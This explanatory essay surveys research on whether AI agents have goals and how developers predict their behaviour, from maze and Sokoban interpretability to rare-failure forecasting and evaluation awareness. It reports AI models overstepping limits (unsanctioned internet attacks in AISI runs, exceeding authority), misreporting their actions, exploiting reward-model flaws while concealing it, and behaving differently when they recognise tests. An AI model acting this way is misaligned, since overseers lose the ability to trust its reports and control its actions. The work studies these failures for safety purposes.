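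In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) ran the agent in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. Guessing "cheese" every time would have been right in 71.4% of the mazes, while a formula that used three distances was right in 82.4%. One of these was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which helped predict the choice even after controlling for the number of steps. This distance shouldn't matter if the agent chose only by the length of the route. They concluded that seeing the cheese nearby triggers the agent to pursue it, and that the network has more than one goal, depending on context.

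About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids of 16 by 16, called channels, each laid out like a map of the maze. By looking through them, the researchers found 11 channels that were active where the cheese was. They then replaced the activations in these channels with ones recorded in other mazes. If the cheese was in the same place in the other maze, the agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 11% of cases. If it was somewhere else, the move changed in 40%. The channels therefore mostly carry the cheese's location, with some influence from other things. (The other 60% aren't necessarily failures, since a new location may call for the same move.)

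When the researchers changed just one of the network's 32,768 activations, setting a single value in one channel to 5.5, the agent often walked towards the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure this effect, they calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of each correct step on the way to the chosen square. For example, steps with probabilities 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give (0.0729)^(1/4), or about 0.52.

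In small mazes, the average per-step probability over all squares was 0.647 with one channel edited and 0.695 with all 11 edited. At 0.647 per step, the agent would follow a ten-step path without a wrong move only 1.3% of the time. It was also harder to send the agent to places far from its usual route to the top-right corner. Putting real cheese on a square worked better than any edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers hadn't found.

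Mini and colleagues call this retargeting the policy, but the term can suggest too much. The channels record where the cheese is, so raising an activation at some spot is much like giving the agent false information that there is cheese there. It does not change whatever makes the agent go to cheese.

Another of their experiments supports the same conclusion. They recorded the network's activations in a maze with and without the cheese and called the difference the cheese vector. Subtracting it made the agent much less likely to go to the cheese, often with the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network, but adding it didn't make the agent more likely to go there. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner drew the agent to that corner, but subtracting it didn't keep the agent away. If these vectors controlled the strength of the agent's goals, one would expect adding and subtracting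 them to have opposite effects.

### Plans in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one is on a target. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there and may make the puzzle unsolvable. Three studies looked inside networks that had learned to play Sokoban. The networks share a design called DRC, which runs three layers three times before each move and has no built-in search procedure or model of the rules. But they solve more puzzles if researchers make them wait a few steps before the first move, as if they were using the time to plan.

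*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) used linear probes to look for the agent's plan. For each square of the board, one probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. Another predicted from which side the agent would next step onto it. The smallest probes used only the 32 activations at that square in one layer, and they did far better than probes given the raw board.

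The probes' predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew from both ends at once, and the network sometimes dropped a route that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps, the decoded plan got closer to what the agent eventually did.

They then tested whether the plan causes the moves. They designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" at each square of the short route, and an arrow along the long route at its start. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

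| Layer edited | Agent's walk, probe directions | Agent's walk, random directions | Box's route, probe directions | Box's route, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random edits worked about 30% of the time in most of these tests, so a success rate of 56% is weaker evidence than it first appears. But the results for the agent's walk, and for the box's route at the third layer, leave little doubt that the decoded plan influences behaviour.

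Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a harder test, using difficult ordinary levels and changing individual moves with the formula given earlier. The table shows how well each probe predicted and how often an edit based on it changed the agent's action as intended. The F1 score, which has a maximum of 100, is higher when a probe finds more of the real cases and raises fewer false alarms.

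| What the probe reads | Prediction (F1 score) | Edits that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Which box comes next | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Which target comes next | 54.3 | 4.6% |

The probe for the next box predicts rather well, yet editing the network with it does almost nothing. The network may not use the information the probe reads, or the edits may have been flawed. The researchers changed one square at a time, while the activations at other squares still contained the old plan. Some of the directions they tried to impose would also have got a box stuck. When they counted an edit as successful if it could produce any of the three alternative directions, the success rate rose to 82.5% for boxes but only to 20.7% for the agent.

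A year later, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) showed in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that the earlier weak results were partly due to the probes. They inspected all 96 channels of the network and found that 59 held parts of the planned paths. For example, one channel is active at the squares where a box will move right. Editing these channels directly changed the agent's action in 86.3% of cases with the box channels and 53.2% with the agent channels. The old agent probe had a success rate of 20.7% because it also relied on channels that only correlated with the plan.

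They add that the agent channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box. That probably helps explain why Bush and colleagues had much more success with the agent's route, since their edits applied to the agent's walk towards the boxes.

To check their labels another way, they stopped channels from carrying over information from earlier steps. Doing this to all 59 path channels cut the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%. The cut was 41.3% for 37 path channels picked at random, and 10.5% for the 37 channels that weren't path channels.

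Because each channel had a simple meaning, the researchers could read much of the planning method from the weights:

1. Some weights respond to boxes and targets and mark the first squares of possible routes next to them.
2. Others copy each mark to the next square in the same direction or, more weakly, around a corner. Routes therefore grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
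3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The same copying weights carry these back along the route and erase it.
4. Where two directions compete at a square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

When the researchers removed the suppressing weights between two directions, both routes stayed active. When they made the copying weights 1.4 times as large, the network solved a 40-by-40-square level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 levels. They found the same kinds of mechanism in four more networks trained from other random seeds. They couldn't interpret 21 of the 96 channels.

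This is among the best explanations of a trained network. Taufeeque and colleagues also conclude, more boldly, that the network is a mesa-optimiser, an AI that has learned to pursue a goal through its own internal reasoning. They compare the path activations to a value function, which estimates how good each action is. Their earlier study had concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search, because they found no sign that it scored several plans and picked the best. Both descriptions are understandable given the later account, in which the network compares fragments of routes wherever they meet but doesn't need to score whole plans.

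The same paper gives an example of behavior that suggests the wrong aim. The agent lost 0.1 points for every move in training and prefers short routes, but it doesn't choose them by comparing lengths. The values in the path channels, which determine which route it takes, don't represent length at all. Short routes usually win because they connect a box to a target sooner, and the researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

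Changing an agent's plan also doesn't necessarily change its goal. When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped forcing a worse plan on the network, it usually made a better one and followed it. So the intervention rarely redirected the agent permanently. This recovery is fairly good evidence that the agent is directed at solving the puzzle, since it resumes working toward that outcome once the interference stops.

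### Retargeting the search

If a network plans by searching for ways to reach a goal, developers might be able to keep the search and replace the goal. John Wentworth proposed this in an essay, *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022). Developers would find the network's general search process and its internal concept of what they want it to aim at, such as what the user intends. They would then make that concept the goal of the search.

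The proposal assumes that the AI has concepts matching the ones people care about and a search process that accepts different goals. If both assumptions are true, developers wouldn't have to worry that training had given the AI some other aim, because they would set the aim themselves, though they would still have to choose a good one. Wentworth didn't think the method was robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. He also expected developers to have to repeat the operation during training, before a partly formed search could cause trouble.

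The concepts may be a weak point. Another essay, *the pointer resolution problem*, warns that even if a model has concepts for what people care about, they could be very fuzzy.

Most of the discussion under Wentworth's essay was about the search. Rohin Shah doubted that capable systems would contain a search of the right kind, because searching takes a lot of computation. A model that can perform 10^15 operations can't compare 10^100 plans. It might compare ten, and then most of the work is coming up with those ten. If the server agent thinks of ten ways to cut the bill, and developers replace its final test with "respects the user's wishes", it will pick the least objectionable of those ten.

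Wentworth replied that the shortcuts a search relies on can be general too. A standard method called A* chooses which square of a maze to explore next by adding the steps taken so far to an estimate of the distance left. One good estimate is the straight-line distance, found by ignoring the walls. If the cheese is 3 squares across and 4 up, the estimate is 5. If someone moves it to 6 across and 8 up, the same formula gives 10, with no relearning needed.

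Another commenter replied with the example of Stockfish, a chess program that owes much of its speed to shortcuts for judging who is likely to win. Someone could quickly change its goal to keeping as many pawns as possible, but its shortcuts and endgame tables would then be useless, and it would lose to a program built for that goal.

Wentworth's best evidence was the range of things a colleague had to do at work, including handling neighbours' complaints, finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas. Someone who can do all that must have a search process that accepts new goals. Shah eventually agreed that an AI could plausibly be built this way, using a general search for each subproblem, so that developers would need to change only the outermost goal. He still expected real systems to depend more on habits suited to their training.

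The game-playing networks give the proposal some support. Changing one number in the maze network could send the agent somewhere else, and the Sokoban network builds routes from wherever the boxes and targets are. But both examples change only the goal's location, not the kind of goal. The weights that start a Sokoban route respond to boxes and targets, and the weights that copy the route encode how boxes move. Nothing in the studies suggests that anyone could use these weights to plan for a different aim, such as lining the boxes up along a wall. The maze network also has at least two competing destinations and an unknown number of circuits for one of them, so there is no single place to change its goal.

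These are small networks that each learned one game, and a network that only plays Sokoban doesn't need a search that accepts other goals. Wentworth's argument is about systems that must handle many kinds of tasks, so language models are a better test of it.

### A language model in a grid world

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tested GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open-weight model from OpenAI. The model saw a complete map of a grid as text, with one token for each cell, and chose one step at a time towards a goal square. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 cells, and from open floors to dense mazes. The model made more mistakes on larger and denser grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to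 incidental features of the layout.

Some of the grids contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. With the door removed, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. In those grids, 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. In another test, the model could take either of two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it, and it collected the key in 67.3% of runs.

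The researchers suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes competes with the goal in the prompt. Belrose and Pope's idea of many habits fits this better than a single goal of reaching the square. But the effect is small, since the model still reached the goal in 98.9% of the runs with the useless key.

To find out what the model represented, the researchers trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations just before it began to reason. On 11 by 11 grids, a linear probe identified 39.1% of cells correctly. A probe with an extra layer, which can combine activations in more complicated ways, reached 75.7%. The resulting maps usually included the agent and the goal but also marked several neighbouring cells, and they showed walls poorly. Even on the largest grids, the best guess for the agent or the goal was on average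 less than two steps from the correct cell.

An agent with an inaccurate map may choose a move that is right on its map but wrong on the real grid. The researchers therefore checked the model's moves against the decoded map and found that 82.5% were right. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% on average were right on the decoded one. They take this as a sign that many mistakes come from an imprecise picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

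That may be true, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Averaged over the grid sizes, about 87% of the model's moves were right on the real grid, so the real grid explains its behaviour better than the map that is supposed to represent its beliefs. Any inaccurate map will also make some wrong moves look right by chance. The researchers got a better fit by allowing up to ten possible positions for the agent and the goal, but with that many positions, most moves will lead towards one of them.

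They also used a probe to try to decode the model's next ten moves at once. The probe got the first move right 41.5% of the time using activations from before the model had reasoned, and 66.5% using those from after. But it decoded longer plans better from the earlier activations, getting the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases, and did worse with the later ones. The accuracy of the maps also fell during reasoning, from about 75% to 60%. The activations the researchers examined seem to encode a rough map of the whole grid before reasoning and little more than the next move afterward.

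Random guessing is a weak baseline for the 7.3% success rate. It would predict all five moves correctly only 0.1% of the time, but paths through a grid often run straight, so guessing "right" five times in a row would also beat it. A larger probe did no better overall, which is some evidence that the probe wasn't solving the mazes itself.

The study lacks the kind of intervention that settled the question in Sokoban. The researchers replaced activations with ones from a grid where the agent or the goal stood elsewhere. The model's choice changed only when they replaced activations in every layer at once, either at the tokens that spell out the grid or at the token just before the answer. Replacing every layer's activations at the grid tokens is close to giving the model a different grid to read, so its effect is weak evidence of where the model keeps its plan. Editing single layers at the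 places where the probes had worked did not change the choice. Probes can read the maps and plans at those places, but nobody has shown that the model uses them there.

### Looking for a hidden objective

Researchers already knew about the cheese and the Sokoban targets when they looked for them inside the networks. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a 2025 paper by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, tested whether investigators could find an objective that they didn't know about.

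Researchers trained a model on invented documents about reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. The documents described dozens of supposed flaws in these programs, such as a tendency to give recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit some of these flaws and to avoid admitting it. The model went on to exploit other flaws from the documents, which it had never been rewarded for exploiting. This suggests that the model had learned a general aim of doing whatever reward models score highly, and not just the specific exploits it was trained on.

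Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and did not find it. The successful teams searched the training data, tried to provoke behavior that would reveal the objective, and used sparse autoencoders to look for suspicious features in the model's activations.

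Four teams are too few to show how much each kind of access helped. Access to the training data may have helped as much as access to the weights, because the data included the documents that taught the model its objective. There would be no such documents if the objective had emerged by accident.

Later tests had lower success rates. Anthropic built an AI agent to play the same game, and the agent found the root cause in 13% of attempts. Combining the findings of many parallel investigations raised this to 42%. *AuditBench* (2026) is a broader test with 56 models, each hiding one of 14 kinds of behaviour. It found that models trained on invented documents were easier to expose than models trained on examples of the behaviour, which supports the worry about the original game. It also found that some tools that gave good evidence on their own didn't help an AI investigator much, because the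 investigator used them badly or misread the results.

### Asking another model to describe activations

Someone who builds a probe has to decide in advance what to look for. Adam Karvonen and colleagues tried to remove this limit in *Activation Oracles* (2025) by training a language model to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary English. An investigator can then ask whether a model is hiding something without first collecting examples of everything it might hide.

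The oracle may make things up, because it is a language model and will produce a fluent answer whether or not the activations contain one. It may also guess from the topic of the conversation. Karvonen and colleagues therefore tested it on models whose secrets they knew, including some trained to give hints about a word without writing it. The oracle could recover facts that a model had learned in training and that didn't appear in the text the model was reading, so it can't have been guessing from the text alone.

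An oracle that succeeds on known secrets can still be wrong about an unknown one. Like a probe, it shows what someone can read from the activations, not what the model does with them. If an oracle reported that the server agent wanted approval, an investigator would still need to alter the activations behind that answer and see whether the agent stopped seeking approval.

### What counts as an example of a goal

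Training a probe requires labeled examples. The labeling is easy for "a box will move right from this square", because anyone can check once the game is over, but much harder for "this system has a goal".

Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera tried to detect goal-directedness in general. According to Rajcic and Søgaard, Xu and Rivera trained classifiers on the activations of models that had learned from either sparse or dense feedback, and treated the models with sparse feedback as goal-directed. Rajcic and Søgaard object that such methods rely on familiar examples of systems with goals, in the hope that the classifier will generalise. Without exact criteria for having a goal, nobody can properly check whether it has generalised. A classifier that separates the two groups perfectly can distinguish two kinds of training, but it recognises goals only if Xu and Rivera were right to treat sparse feedback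 as a sign of goal-directedness.

They also argue that a goal need not be completely encoded inside an agent. A mouse might search for something yellow and find cheese every time, because cheese is the only yellow thing in its world. Nothing in its brain distinguishes cheese from other yellow things, so what it is looking for depends partly on its surroundings. They mention research on real mice whose brains track their progress through a task, which suggests that an animal can reach a goal without explicitly representing it. The Sokoban network's preference for short routes is similar, because the values that decide between routes don't represent length.

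Their own experiment is less convincing. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial sorting tasks, and tested whether another classifier could tell from the raw weights which task a network had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that goals aren't directly encoded, because networks can achieve the same goal in many different ways.

However, raw weights are unusually hard to interpret. Even the two-weight network described earlier could compute the same function with different weights, and larger networks can do so in many more ways. Running the networks on a few inputs would have been enough to tell the two groups apart. The maze and Sokoban studies avoided this problem by reading activations while a network ran. Taufeeque and colleagues even found matching channels in separately trained networks by labelling each channel by the moves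 it predicted instead of its position in the network.

The objection about labels is harder to answer. To train a probe for "wants the user's approval", developers would need examples of agents that want approval and agents that want the lowest bill. They could deliberately train some of each, as Anthropic did with its hidden objective, and check that the two kinds act differently when a cheap option would annoy the user. The probe might then work well on those agents but miss one that came to want approval by accident, because that agent could represent the goal differently and developers would have had no labelled examples like it.

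## Predicting a policy in untested situations

Developers who can't read an agent's goal from its activations may still want to predict what it will do. For the agent that manages a company's servers, this could mean predicting an average (what share of its tasks it will finish), a single act (whether it will shut down one particular machine tonight), a rare failure (whether it will delete the backups even once this year), or behaviour in a new kind of situation (what it will do when it first gets control of a supplier's servers). Tests help a lot with predicting the average and much less with the others.

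### What a clean record establishes

If the agent finishes 700 of 1,000 test tasks, its true success rate on such tasks is probably between 67% and 73%. That range predicts next month's average well, but someone who predicts success on every individual task will still be wrong about three times in ten. One early token can decide whether a task fails, as it did for the coding agents.

Rare failures need far more tests. If a failure has probability p on each trial, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. For p = 0.03% and n = 10,000,

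(1 − 0.0003)^10,000 ≈ 0.05

If an agent's true failure rate were 0.03%, it would get through 10,000 trials without a failure only about 5% of the time. Developers who see no failures in 10,000 trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 0.03%. In general, the upper limit after n trials without a failure is roughly 3/n. If people use the agent ten million times a day, a rate at that limit would mean 3,000 failures a day. The true number may be zero, but lowering the limit to one failure a day would take 30 million trials without a failure.

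The calculation also assumes that each trial is a random draw from the situations the agent will face in use. Suppose 1% of real requests arrive at the end of a quarter, when managers are pressing for a lower bill, and the tests include no such requests. The agent could delete the backups in all of those cases, 100,000 times a day, and still pass all 10,000 tests.

Repeating prompts can make test results look like stronger evidence than they are. Testers who run 100 prompts 100 times each have 10,000 results, but if failures depend mainly on the prompt, they have effectively run 100 trials. If they see no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is then about 3%, rather than the 0.03% that 10,000 independent trials would give.

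### Ten runs out of 122

Some failures are common enough to measure directly. In its August 2026 *Incident Report*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported running a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. AISI found no evidence that this caused real-world harm.

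Ten runs out of 122 is 8%, with a 95% range of roughly 4.5% to 14%. But this rate combines very different models.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The pooled figure greatly understates the failure rate for Mythos 5 and probably overstates it for most of the others. It also depends on how many runs each model got. If AISI had run Mythos 5 twice as often and it had failed at the same rate, the pooled rate would have risen to 12% without any change in the models. The other five models had no failures in 44 runs between them, but their failure rate could still be as high as nearly 7%, even if all five behave alike.

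The runs weren't fully independent, because one agent left material online that later agents found and used. The true range is therefore wider than the calculated one. The conditions were also unusual. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge within the intended limits. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other contexts.

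AISI had itself relied on the record of older models to predict how a newer one would behave, and the prediction failed. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier generations of models, and it acknowledges that it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough. It also hadn't specifically told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because the need for such an instruction hadn't been clear with models trained to behave well.

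Testers can now look for this kind of failure. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that AISI found GPT-6 Astra more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulation.

### Forecasting from the worst cases

A test without failures can still provide information about how likely failures are. Two prompts may both produce a refusal when tested, even though one would produce a harmful answer once in a thousand attempts and the other once in a billion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses these probabilities to forecast failures that haven't happened yet.

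They first estimate, for each prompt in a small sample, how likely it is to produce the unwanted behaviour. Then they look at how the worst prompts get worse as the sample grows. Let Q(n) be the probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that it roughly follows

−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

where C and k are constants that they fit to the ten worst prompts in the sample. Each tenfold increase in n therefore multiplies −ln Q by the same factor.

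Suppose the worst prompt in 100 produces the behaviour once in 10,000 attempts, and the worst in 1,000 produces it once in 1,000 attempts. If Q is the worst prompt's probability of producing the behaviour, this tenfold increase in prompts multiplies −ln Q by 0.75, from 9.21 to 6.91. If the next two tenfold increases do the same, −ln Q falls to 5.18 and then 3.89. The developers should therefore expect the worst of 100,000 prompts to produce the behaviour in about 2% of attempts.

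An unlikely outcome can also become likely over many attempts. If 10,000 people each send a prompt that works once in 10,000 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on prompts asking Claude models for dangerous chemical or biological information. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. In a broader comparison using samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, 72% did. Some forecasts missed by much more, and the average error in that comparison was a factor of about 50. A simpler statistical method had an average error of a factor of about 250 and underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

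They also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 different descriptions of its job and personality, then asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Forecasts of its highest probability of choosing the bad option were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. The advantage was much smaller (0.14 compared with 0.18) when no description in the sample had made the bad option the more likely choice, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

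The method forecasts what will happen with more prompts of the same kind. It can't account for attackers who change their approach after failing, or for customers who put a model to a new use. The forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts, while companies go from hundreds or thousands of test prompts to billions of real ones a day. The method would also be expensive for agents, because measuring a one-in-10,000 probability by repetition takes tens of thousands of complete runs of a single task.

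### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Developers have no sample to extrapolate from in a new kind of situation, but knowing whether a model's mistakes tend to follow a pattern would still help. If an agent reliably pursues the wrong outcome, someone who identifies that outcome can predict much of what it will do. Knowing about past mistakes is less useful when they are erratic.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure this by splitting a model's error into two parts:

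error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance measures how widely its answers scatter around their average. Suppose the server agent is estimating a saving that is actually $100, and it answers $98 half the time and $114 the other half. Its average answer is $106, so bias² is 6² = 36. Each answer is $8 away from the average, so the variance is 8² = 64. The total error is 100, and variance makes up 64% of it. Hägele and colleagues call this share error-incoherence. An agent that always answered $110 would have the same total error but an error-incoherence of zero.

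Researchers gave models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini the same tasks repeatedly, usually at least 30 times each. The tasks included science questions, software repairs and questions about safety. On all of them, errors were less consistent when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

Harder questions also tend to need longer reasoning, which could explain the result. So the researchers compared attempts at the same question, splitting them at the median reasoning length. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were less consistent.

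The effect of model size was mixed. On easy general-knowledge questions, larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent than those of smaller ones. On the hardest questions, their errors were as inconsistent as those of smaller models or slightly more so, though this trend was noisy. In another experiment, networks learned to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As the networks got larger, bias fell much faster than variance.

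Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, the failures are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the pursuit of a stable wrong goal. They make an exception for badly chosen training objectives, where they expect bias to dominate as models improve.

### Disputes over the "hot mess"

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that incoherence measures only the share of a model's error that is scattered. A model that almost never errs can still score close to 100% if its few errors are scattered. Such a model might be extremely capable, and its score would be no reason to think it couldn't pursue a harmful goal. One of the paper's authors replied in the comments that a high score would still be good news, because any goal the model hadn't been trained to pursue would be less likely to stay the same across copies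 and over time. The author also agreed that parts of the blog post accompanying the paper were sloppy, and the researchers revised it.

RobertM also thinks that in most of the experiments, errors become more consistent as models get larger, or stay equally consistent. The author answered that this depends on how one weighs the experiments, and that the link between inconsistency and task length is much stronger. But *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions what causes that link. A long argument may justify more of the possible answers to a question than a short one. If so, answers from longer attempts would vary more because of the questions, whichever model was answering them.

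The most important disagreement is about models that deceive their testers. RobertM says the paper excludes them by assumption. The author replied that a deceptive model would count as a case of bias, because it consistently brings about an outcome that people don't want. That is true if the model brings about that outcome during the measurement. If it behaves well whenever someone is testing it, the testers see no errors to divide into bias and variance.

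A model's errors can also differ between runs even if it acts purposefully within each one. The study didn't measure whether errors within a single run are consistent with each other, as one author acknowledged. This matters in AISI's results, where Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in only 9 of its 43 runs. That looks erratic, but AISI describes the most serious case as a sustained effort to complete the task.

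### Why the remedy depends on the error

Averaging several answers reduces variance but not bias. If the server agent averages four independent estimates, the variance falls from 64 to 16 and the total error from 100 to 52. With a thousand estimates, the error is still just over 36. Hägele and colleagues found the same pattern when they averaged o4-mini's answers to science questions.

Suppose the agent randomly decides to delete the backups in one run out of 100. Its developers could require three independent copies to agree before any deletion, which would reduce the chance of deletion to one in a million. But if the agent deletes backups whenever this lowers the bill, all three copies will agree to delete them in those cases. The developers would then have to change what the agent is trained to do or deny it access to the backups.

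The two kinds of error also look different in tests. Erratic deletions should occur at about the same rate in tests as in similar real use. A wrong goal may cause no failures until a test puts it in conflict with the right one, as moving the coin did in CoinRun.

Safeguards against erratic errors have limits too. Three copies given the same confusing instructions may make the same mistake, and averaging several attempts isn't possible when an action can't be undone. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that inconsistent errors have at least three causes, which need different fixes.

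### Models that recognise tests

All these methods assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. That assumption may fail if the model can tell the two apart, an ability called evaluation awareness. A model that detects a test might behave better because it is being watched, or worse because it infers that its actions will have no real consequences.

Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests and always behaves well when it does. Of 10,000 trials without a failure, only 2,000 provide evidence about its behaviour in real use. The upper limit on its failure rate therefore rises from 0.03% to 0.15%, which allows up to 15,000 failures a day if the model is used ten million times a day. If it recognises every test, the trials set no limit on its failure rate.

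In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well twelve models could tell tests from real use. They collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, including both conversations and coding work. They asked each model up to five questions about every record, such as whether someone would use the output or score it. Each record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

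The main measure is roughly the chance that a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. Results ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models each scored higher than the older models tested from the same company.

Li and colleagues regard these figures as an upper bound on what models notice unprompted, since a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so spontaneously. But a model could hide its ability by answering dishonestly, which they didn't test. The results also depend on the choice of records. Every model they compared rated real conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most lifelike, and which model wrote a conversation accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores.

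This complicates one way of making tests more realistic, in which testers take a real conversation, delete the last reply and have the new model write a new one. Li and colleagues replaced up to nine of the last messages, and differences due to the original model remained.

A model may recognise a test without behaving differently because of it. To find out whether this recognition affects Claude Opus 4.6's behaviour, Anthropic suppressed the activations associated with evaluation awareness and repeated some of its tests. In a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, the company reports modest increases in some kinds of bad behaviour, mainly helping with misuse and following harmful instructions from an operator, and limited effects on other tests. Opus 4.6 may therefore help with misuse more often in practice than in tests. But suspecting a test may also be part of how it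 recognises a malicious request, in which case the same suspicion would protect real users.

*Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's later work on Mythos Preview, describes a similar pattern. In about 29% of audits, the model's activations showed signs that it was aware of being tested. Suppressing these signs made it more willing to help with misuse but had little effect on deception or power-seeking. Even with suppression, it misbehaved less than two older Claude models did without it. This is some evidence that the model's policy isn't very different when it is unaware of being tested, provided that researchers suppressed the right activations.

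Models also sometimes write that they think they are being tested. Apollo Research, cited by Li and colleagues, found such remarks in up to a third of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's runs in tests for scheming. More recently, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models. Counting these remarks gives only a lower bound on how often models recognise tests, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

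### Using a model's own explanations

A model's written reasoning might help observers predict what it will do in a new case. A fair test would give two groups of people the same record of the model's past actions and let only one group read its reasoning. If the group that reads it correctly predicts 80% of the model's next choices and the other group predicts 70%, the reasoning improves accuracy by ten percentage points. If both groups predict 70%, the reasoning doesn't help prediction, even if people find it convincing.

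The evidence from recent models is less direct. Anthropic judged that the written reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 is a good reflection of what the model does next. This is encouraging, but it is the developer's overall assessment, and it does not show whether the reasoning predicts what the model would do in a different situation.

There are clear exceptions in other models. In the block-tower task, Gemini 1.5 Pro went against the reasoning it had just written, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did the same when asked about 3 + 5. Anyone who relied on that reasoning would have predicted wrongly.

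A model's written reasoning can also leave out important information. According to *Claude Fable 5*, an online copy of Anthropic's report on its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, Mythos 5 doesn't always mention when it suspects it is being tested or is thinking about how its work will be graded. Its reasoning is also somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models. Anthropic's analysis of the model's activations indicated that it recognised some reckless actions as transgressive while carrying them out, which an observer who read only the text could have missed.

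Even an accurate explanation of an agent's action may not show which of two goals the agent has. The agent that wants a low bill and the one that wants the user's approval could both truthfully write "I shut this server down because nobody was using it". To learn more, an observer would have to ask the agent what it would do with a server that somebody was using, then check the answer against its actions.

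### GPT-6.1 Astra

According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), OpenAI announced on 28 September that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October 2026. One reason was that, in some internal tests, the model didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and communicating about its work.

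OpenAI had designed the model to handle complex tasks with less human help. Jain told the Wall Street Journal that it had become less "lazy" when tasks got difficult. Mint describes a trade-off between making a model persistent and keeping it from unsafe or unauthorised actions. A persistent agent has more occasions to exceed its authority than one that gives up at the first obstacle.

This was a failure to control the model's policy. OpenAI wanted a model that would stay within its authority and report its actions accurately, and its training hadn't produced one that did so reliably enough. But the tests revealed the problem before release. They didn't have to cover every situation, because one failure is enough to show that a model can fail. Even thousands of successes would only have limited how often it does. Evaluation awareness is also less of a worry here than if the model had passed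 every test. If the model recognised the tests, it overstepped anyway, though it might have been more careful if it had believed the consequences were real.

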